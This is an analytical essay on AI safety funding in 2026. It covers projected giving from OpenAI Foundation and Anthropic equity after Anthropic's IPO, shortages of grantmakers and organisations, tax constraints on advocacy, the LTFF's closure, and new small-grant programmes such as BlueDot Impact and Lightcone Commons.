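The usual estimate of what is coming is by Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three sources at the company valuations of May 2026:

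| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Shares set aside for charity | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |
| Giving per year | 10% of the total | about $37 billion |

The 10% is a judgement. Foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds, which hold money donors have given to charity but not yet directed to particular recipients, pay out 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors gave 15% a year, the result would be about $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds to $100 billion.

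Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving gave a similar figure, about $40 billion a year, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger was repeating Ransohoff's model, as TNW pointed out, so this isn't a second estimate. TNW also noted that his organisation is the one that expects to benefit most. Asked how big Coefficient Giving itself might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

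Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That is two-thirds more than Ransohoff had assumed, but the terms of the giving matter more than the total, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price, which implies they own about 9% of the company rather than 13%. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company has put another 5% of its shares into its own fund, with no timetable for giving the money away. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company adds one share for each one pledged, or three for longer-serving staff.

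Hardly any of this money could have reached a project in 2026. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The shares' value is also uncertain. They opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Anyone who leaves a job to start an organisation because they expect this money is taking a risk similar to the one FTX Future Fund grantees took in 2022.

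None of the estimates includes a figure for AI safety. Five percent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expected to give in 2026. One percent would be $370 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025. Anthropic's recent corporate gifts went mostly to other causes, including $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Its employees will make their own choices and may care more about AI safety than these gifts suggest.

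### Are there too few grantmakers?

Coefficient Giving said staff time was the main limit on how much it could do. By the spring of 2026, it had closed its open call for AI governance proposals so that the same staff could look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, though it would have preferred to do both. It told job candidates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one person fewer would usually delay that money by a year. In May it extended the deadline for those jobs because too few people had applied.

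The field's largest funder nearly tripled its giving and closed one of the main ways for people it doesn't know to approach it. In September it also handed responsibility for its career-change grants to BlueDot Impact. It still accepts proposals for training programmes, events and new organisations, but most of its grants go to work it finds itself.

A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving early in 2026 guessed, after about 20 minutes' work, that 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on choosing AI safety grants. To give away $1.85 billion in a year, each would have to direct an average of $31 million to $62 million. The same person had regularly seen colleagues reject or delay proposals that plausibly met the bar because nobody had time to evaluate them.

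The best evidence that more staff would help comes from Coefficient Giving, whose technical safety team roughly tripled in size between 2024 and 2025 while its grants went from $40 million to more than $140 million. The team thought the new grants did about as much good per dollar as the old ones. If the good opportunities had been nearly used up, extra staff should have found worse ones. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of the work it funded had not finished.

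New funders have also been hiring staff from the older ones. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, who ran a life sciences programme at Coefficient Giving, and Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences held three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and promised decisions on two of them by the summer. By 1 November it had announced no winners and hadn't named a successor to Belinsky. His departure in July may not have caused the delay, but applicants were waiting on evaluators even though the money was already available.

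An occasional SFF evaluator found the shortage hard to believe, and could immediately name five organisations that could do some good with another $10 million, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. SFF's part-time evaluators spend a month or two on a round and then send millions to groups like these. The evaluator argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

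The leader of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants money from several donors, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more, but less than Coefficient Giving's bar requires.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't keep re-examining every grantee.
- It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

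Only the last two are shortages of staff time. The first is a shortage of other donors, and the second would remain however many people Coefficient Giving hired. The team leader also expected new staff to spend most of their time working out strategy and recruiting founders, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications. So the two sides were partly talking about different jobs. Part-timers can quickly check a well-known organisation's request, as they do at SFF, but Coefficient Giving lacks people to find founders for organisations that don't exist yet.

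Parikh, who had been reading applications since before the 2023 shortage, argued in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that giving away billions of dollars well depends more on noticing important ideas that others underrate than on evaluators' hours. He thought full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with the work they fund, which is why the LTFF relied on people who mostly did other things.

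Lightcone Commons is trying to buy part-time judgement of this kind. It pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so a $45 million round would pay its 15 evaluators up to $900,000 in total, or about $60,000 each, for at least 60 to 80 hours' work in their first round. At that pay it has recruited people who would never take a grantmaking job. The drawback is that evaluators earn more by winning funders' trust and directing more money, and earn nothing for persuading funders to hold money back.

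### Are there too few organisations?

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, started from the view that the field has too little absorptive capacity, meaning the amount of money that existing organisations and people could spend well. The fund argues that organisations turn money into work by hiring people and running projects. The field has many courses, fellowships and grants that produce trained people, but far fewer programmes that help someone start an organisation.

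Ransohoff makes the same point about philanthropy in general. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, costs about $10 million a year, so $50 billion a year would fully fund 5,000 organisations of that size. Far fewer than 5,000 good ones exist.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, offers $200,000 to $2 million to get an idea started, $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. When it launched the call, Coefficient Giving wrote that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. It approved $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman only 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

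This shortage also leaves some people without organisations to join. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts wanted to move into AI safety, but found only one or two suitable vacancies in 6 to 12 months of looking. This is a single case, but it fits the fund's argument better than the idea that the field lacks capable people.

The shortage of organisations in 2026 may partly be a result of the earlier shortage of money. MATS received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff, and it now trains several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. If organisations take five or more years to grow like this, some that could have used $50 million in 2026 needed $50,000 in 2023, when the LTFF was turning away projects it would have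 funded a year earlier, though nobody can say how many. MATS and Timaeus are well known because they succeeded, and most small grants don't produce organisations like them.

The Transformative AI Fund's own plans depend on the number of founders being able to grow. Most people who could start something would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising, so a reliable first grant of $25,000 can decide whether they try. BlueDot's Incubator Week, a five-day programme that offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitch it backs, provides a little evidence for this. It had taken 50 people by November, and they had raised more than $10 million from other funders. But BlueDot chose those 50, and some would have found money without it.

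Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", so that its staff can concentrate on the projects they think matter most. Some of the organisations the field lacks may therefore be ones whose founders applied for funding and were refused. Coefficient Giving has $1 billion and good proposals to fund, but it has decided that its staff's time is better spent elsewhere. A smaller funder with lower ambitions could fund the good proposals it turns down.

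### Is political advocacy short of money?

The strongest claim that money is still scarce concerns lobbying in the United States. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, from their taxable income, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. Social welfare groups, known as 501(c)(4)s, can lobby without limit, but gifts to them are not deductible.

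The essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that AI safety research has plenty of money while advocacy groups have almost none. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which the essay calls the biggest AI safety group of its type, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because those companies lobby about everything that affects them. It also doesn't show how much more money the safety groups could have used well.

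Tax deductions let a donor give more to a charity than to a lobbying group for the same personal cost. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can't deduct the first $25,000 (0.5% of income). Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a lobbying group, which would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

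An employer's match can raise that figure a lot. If an employer adds $3 for every $1 that its staff give to charity and nothing for gifts to lobbying groups, the charity receives $4 million, and the lobbying group would have to be about six times as good per dollar to match it. Giving shares instead of cash changes the tax calculation. Most private foundations, donor-advised funds and matching programmes also face legal limits on paying for lobbying, according to the essay. The money expected from AI companies' staff could therefore multiply the budgets of research charities while barely changing those of lobbying groups.

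Readers found weaknesses in the essay's evidence. Its author searched 158 Coefficient Giving grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and counted only three for policy work. One commenter quickly named five more of over $1 million each, including grants to GovAI, a research centre, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Another thought that tax status mattered less than the kind of work. Palisade Research and PauseAI, which campaign on AI risk, can accept tax-deductible gifts but were also short of money, because few large funders like such advocacy. If that commenter is right, changing the law would help less than changing funders' preferences.

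Anthropic had given Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, $20 million when the essay appeared and $40 million by November 2026, according to Canelakes. That is about 130 times what the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million.

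So a group that an AI company is willing to support was no longer poor. Groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI can't expect such support from Anthropic, and they also have trouble getting money from foundations that worry about their own reputations. But the evidence that even these groups are short of money is mixed. ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, perhaps to save staff time, but an organisation that is desperate for money doesn't usually turn away smaller donors.

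### The LTFF's last years

The fund that did most to publicise the 2023 funding shortage closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million unspent, nearly as much as the $4.1 million it had said it was short three years earlier.

Its grantmaking had collapsed well before that. The LTFF gave about $5–6 million a year up to 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants, worth $1,156,340. Its last payout report with reasons and application counts covers the period up to March 2024, so donors couldn't see how many people it rejected after that.

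Incomplete records probably don't account for the fall. The LTFF's public database and EA Funds' payout chart match to the dollar for 2025, although for 2026 the database lists $0.69 million and the chart $1.52 million. Both come from EA Funds, so an unrecorded grant would be missing from both, but unrecorded grants would have to total more than $4 million to bring 2025 up to the level of earlier years.

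Parikh gave several reasons for closing. Other funders now ran large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy, so the LTFF mattered less than it had in 2017. He and the other managers had work they thought more valuable, such as Habryka's on Lightcone Commons. The grants he was most excited about, which went to individuals, to companies, or to work close to politics, were often the most trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was legally responsible for them. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had started to consider only grants the centre could easily handle.

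That last reason suggests that some rejections near the end had causes other than quality or money. Individuals with unusual projects, for whom the LTFF was meant to be the best option, might have had a poor chance because the paperwork was hard. EA Funds says it is improving the process for the new fund.

The LTFF had enough projects worth funding, by its managers' own account, even though it had $3.7 million unspent, which would have lasted more than three years at the 2025 rate. Parikh wrote that the managers did not need to lower their bar significantly to spend what was left, and they set aside about $2.8 million of it for existing applicants and similar projects. That would pay for about 48 grants at the 2025 average of $58,000. The fund lacked managers who wanted to spend their time on it.

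There are two reasons for caution. Some of the projects that the $2.8 million will fund may have first applied in 2026, through Lightcone Commons, in which case the managers could not have funded them earlier. The LTFF may also have received much of the money shortly before it closed. If it already had most of the money in 2025, a $1,000 donation that year paid for nothing until the second half of 2026 at the earliest, whereas in the summer of 2023 it would have gone almost immediately to a waiting project.

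The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time, which the LTFF's managers did not. The fund accepts applications at any time and mostly makes grants below $150,000. Its goal is to raise several times its starting sum. By November none of its grants had appeared in the public database, and its application form included a warning of longer waits than the stated six to eight weeks.

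### Did small projects get the money?

Habryka first planned for Lightcone Commons to give away $15–25 million in its opening round. The funders he listed in July had offered about $24 million in total, including $10 million from Tallinn that depended on others giving as much. By November the platform expected the round to total about $45 million, so around $20 million had come from new donors or larger gifts by the first ones.

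When a budget doubles and the applications stay the same, the funding bar has to fall. On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator ranks projects far beyond the money available, so the software could list what the round would have funded with $20 million and what the other $25 million added, as SFF did for its 2025 round. That list would be the clearest available measure of how far the extra money lowered the bar.

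Manifold Markets announced in November that funders on the platform were giving it $275,000. The LTFF had given the company $200,000 in 2022. The larger grant in 2026 suggests that money may have become easier to get, although the evaluators may rate Manifold more highly than the LTFF did.

The round was also a second chance for people whose applications Lightcone Commons had imported from other funders. Funders and evaluators on the platform can't block each other's grants, as they can in SFF. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on them. The best test of whether waiting projects got money is how many of the roughly 58 that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but didn't fund won grants. Applicants who missed the first round stayed in the queue for a second, due to close in mid-December, and the platform hoped to hold monthly rounds after that.

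For people who want a first small grant, BlueDot Impact changed more than Lightcone Commons did. Between January and the end of October 2026 it gave away about $9.1 million, as much as the LTFF gave in the year to March 2023, when it was at its busiest. BlueDot's totals since it began making grants come from two programmes:

| | Rapid Grants | Career Transition Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Projects, events and travel | Moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity |
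| Largest grant | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Grants made | 1,181 | 95 |
| Total | $3.5 million | $5.65 million |
| Average grant | about $3,000 | about $59,000 |
| Average wait for a decision | 5 days | 12 days |

In the 17 days before 1 November, the two programmes gave out $1.18 million, more than the $1 million a month that the LTFF had called its ideal rate in 2023. Grants arrive unevenly, so such a short period may be misleading.

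Manifund counts about one full-time person at BlueDot working on grants. Over ten months, that person would have had to make about six grants per working day, besides handling rejections. Even if colleagues and AI tools help, most of these applications can't have had the attention that LTFF managers gave theirs. BlueDot has handled the shortage of evaluators by evaluating less, which is reasonable for a $3,000 grant but riskier for a $59,000 one. Some of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, which has in effect paid BlueDot to make small grants that Coefficient's own staff have no time for.

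Some of the near misses that the LTFF published in November 2023 would be better off applying now. The software engineer who wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety fits BlueDot's career grants exactly, and could expect an answer in under two weeks. The engineer's chance of success is unknown, because BlueDot doesn't publish how many applicants it rejects or how it scores them. The researcher who wanted $130,000 for another year of independent alignment work is in a weaker position, because they are not changing careers or founding anything. They would probably have to try the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund or Lightcone Commons, which made its first grants only in autumn 2026.
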